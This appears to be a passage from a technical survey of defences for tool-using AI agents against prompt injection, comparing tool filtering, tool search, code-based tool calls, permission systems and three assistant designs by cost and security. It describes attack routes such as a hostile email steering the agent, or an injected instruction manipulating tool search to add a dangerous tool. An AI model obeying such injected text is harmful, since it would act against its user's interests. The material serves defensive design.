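Refusing a call also adds to the running cost. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) points out that control returns to the agent after a refusal, so the agent has to plan again, which adds the cost of extra model calls. In AgentSys, a failed check can lead the system to clean a tool's output and restart the step. Wen and colleagues limit this by checking only calls that take actions and letting read-only queries through.

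### The cost of long tool lists

In the basic agent loop, the application sends every tool description with every model call. If C tools have descriptions of d tokens each and the task takes r rounds, the descriptions alone account for

C × d × r

input tokens. As an illustration, 100 tools at 250 tokens each over five rounds come to 125,000 tokens, however short the user's request. Many providers charge less for a beginning that repeats from call to call, but the descriptions still occupy the context and give the model more to choose from.

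An application can reduce C by choosing tools before the task begins. One method, tool filtering, has a model select the tools it expects to need and removes the rest. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, it was the only defence that Tool-Guard did not clearly beat on tokens. But in the tests by Li, Cao and Xiao with Qwen3-max, tool filtering reduced utility on AgentDojo from 66.3% to 48.3%. A model that selects tools before it has seen any data will sometimes leave out one that the task needs.

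Searching for tools on demand avoids having to choose them all at the start. The agent begins with one search tool, describes the operation it needs and receives a few matching tool descriptions. It can search again if the task changes unexpectedly. However, a supplier can write a description designed to match many searches. An attacker may also use an injected instruction to control the search words and so add a dangerous tool to the session. The orchestrator should therefore search only a reviewed list, and stop adding powerful tools once the agent has read text from an untrusted source.

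Calling tools from code reduces r and keeps bulky results out of the model's context. For example, a model can write one program that fetches 50 calendar entries, counts the conflicts and returns a number, whereas the basic loop would send all 50 entries back to the model. ACE calls tools from code, so its execution phase needs no model calls.

However, calling tools from code does not guarantee a saving. CaMeL does this too, yet it was the most expensive system in the *AttriGuard* tests. Li, Cao and Xiao attribute its slowness to repeated rounds of writing code for a restricted interpreter. The code also needs a sandbox like the one around ACE's plan worker, because a hostile or faulty program could open files or contact the network directly.

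### The work of maintaining the boundaries

Researchers seldom measure the labour of keeping such a system running, but their designs show what someone has to do.

Each adapter needs a schema that lists more than argument types. For ToolFence, the schema must also state what effect a tool has and which arguments decide where money or data goes. A model drafts the schema from descriptions that the operator controls, and is instructed not to judge a tool by its name. Someone should then check the draft, because the system approves harmless reads automatically and could approve a payment tool misclassified as a read. ACE needs a clearance and a set of privileges for each app, and a sensitivity label for each request.

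Labels and policies go out of date. A new shared folder needs a label, and a new supplier must be added to the list of permitted recipients. Most such errors show up only when the agent refuses a legitimate action. The best measurement of upkeep comes from Kim and Kang's profiles of tool behaviour, which needed a person's attention for three of 32 releases. That is a low burden for four profiles, but a company with a hundred adapters would face such exceptions regularly.

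The operator has to replace credentials on a schedule and immediately after a leak. Five of the assistant's six tools need a credential, and a separate test system doubles that to ten. To replace one without interrupting service, the operator issues the new credential, confirms that the adapter uses it, and then cancels the old one. A broker lets the operator manage these replacements in one place.

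Changes to the protocol take effort as well. After MCP's July 2026 revision, for example, developers had to rewrite servers that relied on sessions.

Faults are harder to trace in a modular agent than in an undivided one, which keeps its whole history in one log. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that failures often cross module boundaries. If a meeting fails to appear in the calendar, the reader may have missed the date, the orchestrator may have rejected its format, the policy engine may have refused the call, or the calendar token may have expired. An engineer can tell which happened only if every module records the same request number. Where possible, these records should hold labels and decisions rather than full text, since a central log containing every email would recreate the single store of private data that the design was meant to avoid.

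Some faults leave the outcome unknown, such as when the connection fails after the agent requests a payment. ToolFence's engine marks the permission as used if the call succeeded and restores it if the service confirms that nothing happened. If neither is certain, the engine holds the permission until someone has established the facts, because a retry could pay the bill twice.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Six adapters form 15 pairs, and if each adapter may run in its current or previous release, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible systems. Pinning every version lets the developer test one of these systems thoroughly, but each adapter update or model change then requires a new test. *AttriGuard* acknowledges that its check may be sensitive to updates of the model that rewrites tool results, although the application's own code would not have changed.

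Tests should include long honest tasks, because small error rates accumulate. If a check correctly passes each legitimate call with probability q, and errors are independent, a task with n calls escapes a false refusal with probability

qⁿ.

With q = 99% and n = 18, this is only 83%. AttriGuard showed the same tendency. Its utility with Llama fell by roughly 20 percentage points in the travel tasks, some of which need 18 calls, while most other combinations of model and task showed no noticeable loss.

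### What shared adapters save

A common protocol offsets some of this work by reducing the number of connections that developers have to build. Without one, connecting M applications to N services takes M × N adapters. With a shared protocol, each application needs one client and each service needs one server, for a total of M + N parts. Four applications and six services would therefore need 24 adapters without the protocol, or ten parts with it. A single application with six services would need six adapters or seven parts, so the developer of a single application saves work only by using servers that others have already written.

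Security work does not shrink as much. Every application that reads an inbox can use the same label for it, but permission to send money depends on which application requests it. A company with four applications and six services may still need 24 sets of rules, even if most are short. A flaw in a shared adapter also affects every application that uses it.

Separate parts are easier to replace and switch off. If the calendar supplier turns hostile, the operator can cancel one credential and remove one adapter while mail and files continue to work. With a shared service account, cancelling the credential would stop everything. Separation also lets a developer use a small, fast model for simple work. Li, Cao and Xiao, for example, had GPT-4.1-mini write and review the permissions for agents built on other models.

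### Three designs for the assistant

Suppose the user asks the assistant to add the meetings in today's mail to the calendar, and one of the ten messages is hostile. The designs and counts below are illustrative, not measured.

The light design keeps the ordinary agent loop. It adds one credential per adapter and the small policy from the section on tool calls.

The medium design keeps those limits and adds permissions for the current request, as ToolFence does. One model writes these permissions, and a reviewing model can extend them.

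The strict design keeps the light design's limits but replaces the agent loop with a program written before the assistant opens the inbox. A separate quarantined model reads each message and returns either "no meeting" or a date and time. The orchestrator creates the entries.

| | Light | Medium | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hostile email can affect | All six operations, within the policy's limits | Inbox reading and calendar editing, plus anything within those limits that the reviewing model wrongly approves | Whether its own calendar entry appears, and its date and time |
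| Model calls for this request | 3 | 4 or 5 | 11 |
| Extra model calls | None | 1 or 2 | 8 |
| Requests lost, out of the five below | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The light design uses three calls, one to request the inbox, one to request the calendar entries and one to write the answer. The strict design uses eleven, one for the program and ten for the messages, and code reports the result.

The five requests are to summarise the mail, add the meetings, answer a supplier who is not in the contact list, pay a plumber who is not a saved payee, and carry out a to-do list to which outsiders can add items. All three designs refuse to email the supplier or pay the plumber until the user adds them. The strict design also fails on the to-do list, except for the kinds of items its program anticipates.

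Tests of comparable systems suggest that written rules add almost no time. With Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, ToolFence took 1.6 times as long as an unprotected agent, while CaMeL took 13 times as long and completed far fewer tasks than ToolFence.

The strict design need not be that slow for a task this narrow. Its ten readers can run at the same time, and each receives one message instead of a growing history. If the user makes the same request every morning, a developer can write and test the program once, which removes the planning call and its errors.

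One assistant can therefore use all three designs. The strict design suits the daily calendar update, because the steps never change and strangers write the input. Open-ended requests such as the to-do list need the medium design, with payments left to the user. The light design with an early fence is enough for a plain summary of the mail. The fence adds no model calls, and it doesn't limit the summary, which needs only the inbox tool.
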